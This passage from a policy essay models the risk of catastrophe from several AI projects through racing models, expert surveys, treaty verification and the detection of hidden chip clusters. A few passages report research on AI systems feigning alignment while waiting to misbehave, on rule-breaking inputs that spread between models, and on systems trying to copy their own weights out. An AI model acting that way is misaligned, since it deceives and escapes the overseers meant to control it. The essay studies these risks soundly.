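Here, P(A | not B) is the chance that project A fails if project B has not. In the example above, B has a 33.5 per cent chance of failing. If B does not fail, the shared flaw cannot be present, and A's risk drops to 5 per cent. The chance that at least one of the two projects fails is therefore about 36.8 per cent, only slightly more than the risk from one project.

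In practice, one apparently safe project would be much weaker evidence. Clymer and colleagues warn that an AI system may pretend to share its developers' aims while it waits for a good opportunity to misbehave. They also describe how a problem could spread to systems that began without it. For example, an input that makes a model break its rules may also make it pass that input to other models. They are writing about one developer's systems, but the same thing could happen between companies whose AI agents exchange messages.

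### Careful and careless builders

Projects may also differ in how careful they are. The chance that the world avoids catastrophe is then the product of each project's separate chance of avoiding it. Suppose eight careful projects carry a 1 per cent risk each and two careless ones carry 20 per cent each. The total risk is about 41 per cent. A ban that stopped only the eight careful projects would leave a 36 per cent risk, while one that stopped only the two careless ones would leave less than 8 per cent.

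A partial restriction can thus work very well if it reaches the most dangerous projects, but those are often the hardest to reach. Companies that worry about the risks are more likely to accept a voluntary limit, and governments that worry about them are more likely to join a treaty. Scher and colleagues warn that "if only cautious actors stop, other parties will continue".

The example assumes that the careless projects are as close to the dangerous level as the careful ones, and that their risk stays the same when the careful ones stop. If the careless builders are years behind, stopping the leaders could still gain valuable time. Competition can also raise p, since a builder who fears losing a race may take less care. And if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that care makes little difference with present methods, the careful projects would be almost as dangerous as the careless ones, and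 closing them would matter more than it does in the example.

### The unilateralist's curse

A project may also be dangerous because sensible, well-meaning people have misjudged it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. They imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. The most optimistic country decides for all, even if none is selfish or biased, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is far too optimistic.

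In their model, the action has a true value, which is negative if it is a bad idea. Each actor estimates that value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one actor mistakes a bad idea for a good one, the chance that at least one of n actors does so is again 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose superintelligence is unsafe to build, and each company has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead by mistake is 41 per cent with five companies and 88 per cent with twenty. The chance of catastrophe is lower if an unsafe project might fail to reach superintelligence or if others might stop it.

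Two assumptions affect how well the model fits AI. It treats the actors' errors as independent, but AI companies draw on much of the same research and may make the same mistakes, in which case the number of companies would matter less. It also assumes that everyone acts for the common good, but companies stand to profit from going ahead, which could make each of them more likely to judge that they should.

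Bostrom and colleagues think people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, defer to others, or demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, with a typical estimation error of 1, two actors do best if each goes ahead only when it estimates the value to be above 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1.

If everyone followed such a policy, the curse would largely disappear. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore argues that the curse does not automatically apply to all actors. But to set the right threshold, actors usually need some idea of how many others face the same decision, which is hard to know when projects are covert. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not clearly support a rule of conformity, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The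 objection is reasonable against a general rule, but a record of mostly reversible decisions is weak evidence about one that could end in extinction. Bostrom and colleagues also think the problem is worse when an action cannot be undone.

The unilateralist's curse can also defeat a ban. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it, any one of them can block it. If twenty countries each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a good treaty harmful, at least one would block it 88 per cent of the time. A near-total ban is therefore more likely to succeed if it can start with a few powerful countries than if it has to wait for everyone. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries join.

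### Failures that people notice

The basic formula assumes that every project carries on whatever happens to the others. Clymer and colleagues call such a model "naive". They consider a company that runs many AI systems and wants to estimate the chance that at least one will cause a catastrophe. If the company catches one of them competently trying to copy its own weights to outside computers, it will probably watch similar systems more closely or change its defences, so the next attempt will have a different chance of success.

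They work through a strict policy in which the company withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one attempt, and keeps them withdrawn until it has made a new case that they are safe. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the company catches any. If attempts are otherwise independent and the systems keep trying, the chance of this is:

P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

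Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding and a 20 per cent chance of being caught by the company, which ends the attempts. The other 75 per cent of the time, it fails unnoticed and another attempt follows. The chance that an attempt succeeds before one is caught never exceeds 5 divided by 25, or 20 per cent, however long the attempts continue. The naive formula, which ignores detection, gives 64 per cent after twenty attempts and approaches 100 per cent as the number grows.

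Clymer and colleagues add two qualifications to their correction. A system that fails without attracting attention may learn how the company's defences work and do better next time. Many systems might also act at once, leaving the company no time to respond to the first attempt.

The correction applies less well to rival projects, because nobody can switch off every frontier project in the world the way a company can switch off its own systems. A failure in one project would make the others safer only if people found out about it, survived it, and either fixed the problem or stopped the other projects. The developers of a covert project would try to hide its failures, and a government that thought the danger was exaggerated might ignore a warning from abroad.

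A partial ban could even reduce the number of warnings. If law-abiding companies stopped and a covert project continued, governments would no longer see the companies' mistakes, which might have persuaded them to act. But those companies would also no longer be able to make a fatal mistake, so investigating and reporting failures is a better response to the loss of warnings than letting dangerous projects continue.

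### What experts estimate

To use any of these formulas, a government needs a value for p. Most published estimates give the risk for the whole world instead.

In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It published the results in September 2026. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in the 2023 survey, and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Answers varied widely, from 1 per cent at the 25th percentile to 25 per cent at the 75th, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and researchers at frontier companies were probably underrepresented because their employers publish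 less than they used to.

An expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave much lower figures in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put this chance at 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100. An ensemble of four AI models produced an estimate of 6 per cent by 2050.

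The panel's estimates depended heavily on how fast AI progresses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's estimate for 2050 is 1 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 5 per cent if it progresses rapidly. For 2100, the figures are 2 and 10 per cent.

Part of the gap between the two surveys comes from their questions. AI Impacts counted a permanent loss of human control even if nobody died, and the institute's panel did not. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a much lower threshold in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, counting a loss of over $100 billion or more than a million deaths as catastrophic. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. These experts thought that if governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, 18 of the 24 had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing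 such harm within five years. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The figures cannot simply be added together, because one event could belong to several categories. A loss of $100 billion is also far smaller than a global catastrophe.

Individual estimates differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, according to Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent was not an unreasonable estimate, but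 added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, goes further and argues that these numbers come from no validated model and give vague intuitions a false appearance of precision. Forecasters cannot check their record on extinction as they can on elections. Harford suggests that we might learn something about the larger risk from smaller, observable losses. But a good record on small disasters may not carry over to large ones if the large ones would happen in a different way.

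The question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), is about "future AI advances" in general, so respondents may have taken future restrictions into account. Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected warning events to prompt protective measures before a catastrophe became so deadly, so their figures may understate the risk from unrestricted projects.

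To convert an estimate of the world's total risk into a risk per project, you have to assume how many projects there are and how their risks are related. In September 2025, Amodei gave a figure of 25 per cent, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. If five equally risky and independent projects accounted for all of that risk, each would have a risk of 1 − 0.75^(1/5), or about 5.6 per cent. This is slightly more than a fifth of 25 per cent because more than one project might fail. With ten projects, each would have a risk of about 2.8 per cent.

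Under those assumptions, closing four of the five projects would lower the risk from 25 to 5.6 per cent. If a shared flaw accounted for 20 of the 25 percentage points, closing four would lower the risk only to about 21 per cent. If a shared flaw accounted for all 25, closing four would not lower the risk at all.

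## Economic models of racing and partial restraint

The calculations so far mostly treated p, the chance that one project causes a catastrophe, as fixed. But a lab that fears losing a race may take less care. Economists have modeled this incentive, and their models show how the danger can change as competitors join a race and how much of it remains when only some of them hold back.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

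*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and precautions slow a team down. A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival wins safely, the losers get 1 − k, where k is the level of enmity between teams. At k = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at k = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same idea to companies, which may prefer a competitor's victory to a disaster that damages the economy they all depend on.

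Suppose each team chooses a safety level s, its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, and its speed is its ability minus s. A team values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's at 1 − k. The teams know one another's abilities, and the best team leads the second by a margin d. If the leader chooses s, the second team can overtake by setting its safety just below s − d. Its expected payoff is then about s − d, compared with s(1 − k) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking gives the higher payoff whenever s is greater than d/k, so the leader must keep its safety level at or below d/k to stay ahead. Additional teams usually narrow the gap between the best two, which makes the winner less careful. If k is 1 and abilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average risk of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

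Under other conditions, extra teams lower the risk. Suppose each of n teams knows only its own ability, c. If every team responds as well as it can to the others, its safety is c/[1 + k(n − 1)], up to a maximum of 1. Each team therefore takes less care as n grows. But the best of five teams is usually more able than the best of two, so it can take more care and still win. With abilities between 0 and 1 and k at 1, the first effect is larger, and going from two teams to five again raises the risk from 67 to 83 per cent. If abilities instead range from 0 to 10, ability matters much more than the speed a team loses to precautions, and the same change lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent.

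### Risk that builds up month by month

Newer models follow a race over time, so they need a measure of danger that can change from month to month. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Hazards can be added over months and across independent projects. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. For example, a hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11 per cent.

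Gan divides the hazard into two parts. One comes from having a powerful system in use, and it grows with every month the system runs. The other comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances. Slowing down increases the first part, because each system runs for longer, and does not by itself reduce the second. Delay therefore helps only if researchers use the time to make later systems safer. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard of every later system to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

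The scenario starts with an AI that can automate software engineering and ends with one that surpasses the best human experts at virtually every mental task. Moving from the first to the second at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, defined here as irreversible loss of human control. Gan takes both numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrations.

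### What each additional lab changes

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable, while 5 per cent always goes to safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they survive, they compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

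To find how fast the labs go, Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the total hazard before they accept it. Under a common rule all the labs wait equally, so no lab's chance of winning the prize changes. The only cost is receiving the money a month later, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent, or 0.0025. The labs therefore accept any month of delay that reduces the total hazard by at least 0.0025.

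A lab choosing for itself demands more. It counts what it would lose in a catastrophe, but not what its two rivals would lose, so it counts only a third of the harm its speed does to the industry. That raises the required reduction to 0.75 per cent. Waiting also gives its rivals a better chance at the prize, which adds another 7.5 points. For n labs, the required reduction is:

nr + κ(n − 1)π

Here r is the loss from waiting a month (0.25 per cent), κ is the advantage from a month's head start (7.5 per cent), and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, π is a half and the total is about 8.3 per cent, 33 times the figure under a common rule.

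| | Computing power spent on capability | Time to the final level | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan set the advantage of a head start so that three labs would race at the 75 per cent pace in the table. That figure is therefore an input, and the other rows follow from it.

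The risk rises from 53 to 81 per cent only because each lab goes faster. Gan's baseline divides the hazard by the number of labs, so four labs working at a given pace are together no more dangerous than two at the same pace. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that every lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. With more than three labs, each may then slow down because it has a smaller chance of winning the prize, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

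With only one lab, the formula gives 0.25 per cent, the same as under a common rule. A lone lab that understood the danger and valued its own survival would go very slowly, since it would have no rival to beat. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a very different single project, whose builders don't know that they will lose control. The lone lab also differs from a covert project, which would usually have rivals or fear that it did.

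Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which the industry's total resources are fixed, whereas in Gan's model each new lab adds its own computing power to the race. The firms in their model divide the fixed pool between speed and safety, and when more firms share it, a larger part goes to speed.

Firms keep racing once there are enough of them, even though each expects that reaching its goal would leave it worse off. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why company heads who warn of disaster keep building while asking for regulation that would bind their competitors.

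The number of firms also determines whether limits on computing power help. More resources per firm always bring the dangerous technology sooner, but when there are few firms, they can also lower the risk because each firm can do more safety work. A cap on chips could therefore make a small group of law-abiding labs more dangerous, unless it was low enough to keep them from reaching the dangerous level.

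In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), competition can lead a firm to release its AI too early, in order to be first, or too late, in order to learn from its rivals' experiments. Releasing too early is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. Similar methods can therefore increase the danger both by giving projects a shared flaw and by making them hurry.

### One lab's restraint

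In Gan's model, regulating only one of three labs reduces the chance of catastrophe by 27 per cent as much as regulating all three. If that lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals also slow down, but only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent.

Most of this gain comes from the restrained lab itself. If its rivals kept spending 50 per cent, removing nearly all of the lab's hazard would lower the risk to about 61 per cent. The rivals' slower pace accounts for only the remaining four points. Milder restraint has a similar result. A lab that cuts its own share to 10 per cent lowers the risk to 68 per cent, while a common rule at 10 per cent lowers it to 52 per cent.

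Rivals might not slow down at all. Gan finds that when all labs are moving at nearly the same speed, rivals slow down if the prize is large relative to the rest of their value and speed up if it is small. The baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these cases. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, as UChicago Harris describes it, competitors slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution. A promise that others doubt, or that the company could quietly break, would not have this effect.

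A rule can also bind every lab but cover only part of what they do. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model the labs race as before. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, the labs would spend the remaining 75 per cent on capability, and the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. If a common rule on speed were added, the risk would be 4 per cent.

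### Publishing every discovery

In Gan's model, the labs slow down without any direct limit on their speed if every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. Because they all work from the same knowledge, no lab can get ahead, and hurrying no longer improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research also brings everyone's arrival closer and raises everyone's hazard in the same proportion. Each lab therefore faces the same choice as the industry as a whole and moves at the pace the common rule would set.

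If labs kept their discoveries private, removing the reward for haste would not be quite enough. Each lab would still ignore its rivals' losses, so the risk would be 12 per cent instead of 6.

In practice, labs would publish their findings late and incompletely. A lab that released its findings six months after making them would have a six-month head start, which would restore some of the reward for racing. Gan's model of publication leaves out foreign competitors, who could also use the findings, and assumes that every reader fears a catastrophe as much as the labs do. Publication would be much more dangerous if it gave a reckless project the knowledge it lacked.

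### Restraint without a treaty

Competitors might also hold back because they fear a disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to one, while safety knowledge advances at a constant speed between zero and one. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety researchers can handle. If it goes further, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

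Suppose safety knowledge advances at half the top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If both race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profits grow faster by half the difference, or 0.5. At a constant hazard below 0.5, this extra growth is worth the danger, and the firms race. Above 0.5, each firm would prefer that both slow down. But a firm that slows while its rival races gives up half of its own rate of 2, or 1.0, so it has no reason to slow alone until the hazard exceeds 1.0. Between 0.5 and 1.0, either outcome can last. The firms may both race because each expects the other to, or both hold back because each knows the other would respond to a breach by racing.

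Greater danger thus makes voluntary restraint easier, but only if the firms recognise the danger and can observe each other. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see how far the firm has advanced. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of hazard, restraint may last only if the delay is short enough. At high hazard, restraint can last however long the delay is, although a race is also possible.

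*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) is less optimistic. It concludes that the race can stop only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin, and it calculates how much private liability this would take. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model already stand to lose all their future profits, and they know the hazard exactly. A company that thinks its own system is safe would have no such reason to stop.

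### When the follower keeps going

Unlike the models above, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes a foreign government that can ignore domestic rules. In its model, a leading country is six months ahead of a follower, which advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

This is twice the size of the lead because a stopped leader has fewer and fewer new ideas to pass on. Let G be the gap in capability, a the follower's own speed, and δ the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. If these rates stay constant, the catch-up time is:

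ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

The follower advances quickly at first because it has much to learn from the leader, but as the gap closes it relies more on its own, slower research. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated that, for both to be true, about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress must come from what it learns from the leader. The 12 months are therefore an assumption, and would be too long an estimate for a follower that could do more of its own research. A follower that had kept pace without any help from the leader would catch up in six months, or in 4.4 months if it also had as much computing power as the leader.

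Better security can therefore lengthen the time the follower needs to catch up. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends this time from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip export controls might, extends it to 13.5 months.

Gan then tests limits that bind only the leading country. The follower continues at full speed, and its safety research is half as productive. In one version, the danger from both countries ends as soon as either reaches the final level, perhaps because its AI can defend against the other's. In the other, each country remains dangerous until it reaches that level itself.

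| Limit on the leading country | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both must finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Fixed shares: 5% capability, 25% safety | 41% | 86% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Research may use only older models | 87% | 97% |

The ceiling on monthly risk and the rule about older models both make the leader's AI safer. Without a follower, they would lower the risk from 75 per cent to 65 and 68 per cent respectively. With a follower, they raise the global risk to 97 and 87 per cent in the first version. This is because they slow the leader mostly near the end, when its systems are most powerful, which lets the follower get close and leaves the world with two very dangerous programmes for longer. Fixed shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly and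 do much better.

Whether domestic limits make the world more dangerous depends on what ends the danger. If it ends only when both countries reach the final level, neither limit raises the risk above that of an unrestricted race, but neither lowers it much. Even the 12-month pause leaves a 94 per cent risk, because the follower still races to the final level. Under these assumptions, one unrestricted follower is enough to make catastrophe very likely. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety advances, the risk after the pause would fall to 47 per cent, so a country that held back would have good reason to share its safety research.

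### Why a mutual pause gets harder to keep

If both countries pause, the follower no longer catches up with the leader, and both can continue safety research. In the version of the model where the first country to finish ends the danger, a mutual pause of 12 months lowers the risk from 80 to 27 per cent, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3 per cent. But each country must trust the other not to advance secretly, or be able to respond in time if it does.

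In Gan's scenario, the time to respond to cheating shrinks even while both countries obey the pause, because the stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, so inspectors who look only at each country's best model would see no change. But a secret programme that starts later has more chips with which to close the gap. Gan assumes that four times the computing power doubles the speed of research, so a country's potential research speed doubles each year. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, compared with 8.6 months if it waits a year and 5.7 if it waits two.

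To find how long a pause can last, Gan gives each outcome an invented value for each country:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond in time
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances

Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Suppose inspectors have a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, in which case the other country resumes advancing and both race. A country that cheats then gets 1.0 if caught and 3.2 if not, so its expected payoff is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than obeying.

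A shorter response time requires more frequent checks to keep the chance of detection at 32 per cent. In the example, these checks cost each country 0.86 at the start of the pause and 1.80 after two years. A country gains only 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, and the cost reaches that level 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, inspections strict enough to deter cheating cost each country more than it gains from pausing.

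These inspections make cheating unattractive, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time. That is far too often if one covert project could cause a catastrophe. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance of successful cheating to 10 per cent would cost each country about 5.2 at the start, more than three times what it gains from the pause. A treaty can therefore serve both countries' interests and still fall well short of a near-total ban.

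The last month in which the agreement can hold changes greatly with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month of support |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |
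| Governments expect the risks in the 75% scenario | 10.4, starting from month 6.1 |
| Governments expect the risks in a 25% scenario | 0.1 |

The last two rows show that fear has mixed effects on an agreement. If governments think a race would probably be fatal, a threat to resume racing is not believable until safety research has reduced the danger, so the agreement cannot start immediately. If they think the danger is moderate, a pause is worth too little to justify inspections.

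Growing computing power matters in all these cases because Gan assumes the agreement cannot control it. If a treaty also froze the number of chips, a secret programme would gain no extra computing power by starting later, so only better algorithms could keep shortening the response time. The date matters for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes a five-year pause.

The example also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is a decisive victory. If victory means reaching the final level first, Gan's own simulation contradicts this, because a leader that paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated would restart with far more chips and still finish first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions the values themselves, arguing that governments overestimate what they would gain from racing and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. If governments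 accepted these arguments, they would be less tempted to cheat, and a pause would need fewer inspections.

### Which results survive other assumptions

The percentages in Gan's papers describe a hypothetical scenario, since nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, or how much a month's lead is worth to an AI company. Gan's three papers are preprints, and those by Fudenberg and Koh and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are working papers. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the text, then personally checked the output.

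Within the model, a common rule remains much safer than a race when Gan changes two of the assumptions. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed from 75 to 25 per cent, a common rule still reduces it to 3.8 per cent, although the benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. When Gan varies the length of the dangerous period from 9 to 36 months while holding the reward for a head start fixed, the risk is 66 to 79 per cent in a race and 4 to 10 per cent under a common rule. All these cases assume that safety research works. If it produced nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

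Why labs race is less certain, because the answer depends on the order in which Gan changes the model. At a full-speed risk of 75 per cent, competition for the prize explains 91 per cent of the difference between racing and a common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39 per cent if Gan first makes each lab count its rivals' losses. At a risk of 25 per cent, the figures are 69 and 20 per cent. A policy that removed the commercial prize but left every lab free to choose its speed might therefore achieve much less than the headline result suggests.

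Extra competitors often add danger in these models, but not always. They do in Gan's calculated cases and in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but the 2016 model has exceptions when skill matters enough. The shrinking response time is a more robust result. It appears in every version Gan tested in which countries start with any time to respond, though the agreement fails anywhere from the first month to beyond the thirtieth.

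In the racing models, every lab understands and fears the danger, and races because of what its rivals might do. Such labs would welcome a rule that bound everyone, so a ban could rely partly on their cooperation. The models do not include the kind of builder Carlsmith describes, who does not believe in the danger and whose cooperation a ban could not count on.

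## Estimates of what a hidden project could achieve

In Gan's example of a mutual pause, a government that cheats gets away with it about two times in three, and its secret programme then wins a decisive victory. Whether a real government could do this depends on how many chips it could hide and how quickly it could advance AI with them. The most detailed public estimates accompany *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, under which the United States and China let companies keep improving AI in jointly monitored data centres, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

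### Chips that escape the count

Plan A starts with joint control of new chips. Few companies design and make these chips, so inspectors could follow each chip to a licensed data centre. The two governments would also search for existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the plan, describes this search. Most chips sit in data centres that are hard to hide because they are enormous and some use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, which makes them. The AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way. Each country would then move its chips to sites where the other's auditors could see how they were being used.

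Rodriguez and Cox give a similar figure in their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project. They write that about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare.

The group has also estimated how much computing power China could secretly acquire, and a reader quotes the result in the discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A*. The group is 80 per cent confident that if China began competently diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group's median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later. The scenario's branch about a covert Chinese project uses a smaller number, about 500,000, at a time when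 the world has about 200 million.

These figures fit together fairly well if 200 million is the total for all of them:

| Estimate | Share of world total | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the range | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Remainder if inspectors find 98.5% | 1.5% | 3 million |

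The match is approximate, because the 200 million figure is for the start of 2029 and the percentages are for the start of the deal. But the table shows that finding 98.5 per cent would be a poor result by the group's estimates, while the cheat in the scenario has only a third of the median.

Researchers who rely on public information have fallen far short of 98.5 per cent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78 per cent, to an owner, but has located the buildings that house only 15 per cent. Governments could demand records that Epoch cannot see, and Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips. That would leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

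American export controls have already tested how well governments can track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the median estimate.

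That is already more than the covert project in the scenario has. But some smuggled chips may be running in ordinary data centres that China would declare. Under Plan A, American inspectors would also have access to Chinese sites, which export officials don't have now. Still, the smuggling shows that sales records alone can miss enough chips for a large covert project, so inspectors would also have to search for buildings.

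### Finding the site

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and must remove the same amount of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that this cooling requirement makes the site conspicuous from above. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, but it has large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

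Koopmanschap and Barten base their satellite detection limit on a program that classifies images of buildings. The program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They warn that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than searching a whole country for one. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that some sites are so obscure that no news story, rumour or database mentions them, and that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, one data centre just under 100 megawatts could hold nearly 100,000 H100-equivalents.

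Electricity records can reveal an ordinary-looking building that draws a heavy load day and night. However, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw heavy loads around the clock, and between 335 and 1,325 known data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. A hidden project could also generate its own electricity. In *AI 2040*, for example, the Chinese project is under a hydroelectric dam. With today's chips, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 500 megawatts, though newer chips will probably need less for the same work.

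The table shows how large a site each method could miss, measured in H100-equivalents. The figures for satellites, aircraft and electricity are Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings.

| Method | If nobody hides the site | If someone hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Misses 1,000 | Misses 10,000, may miss 100,000 |
| Aircraft and drones | Miss 100, may miss 1,000 | Miss 10,000, may miss 100,000 |
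| Electricity records | Miss 100, may miss 10,000 | Miss 10,000, may miss 100,000 |
| Chip records | Untraced chips number in the millions | Could miss about a million in total |
| Inspections | Miss any site that nobody suspects | The same |
| Whistleblowers | No known limit, but fewer staff means fewer leaks | The same |

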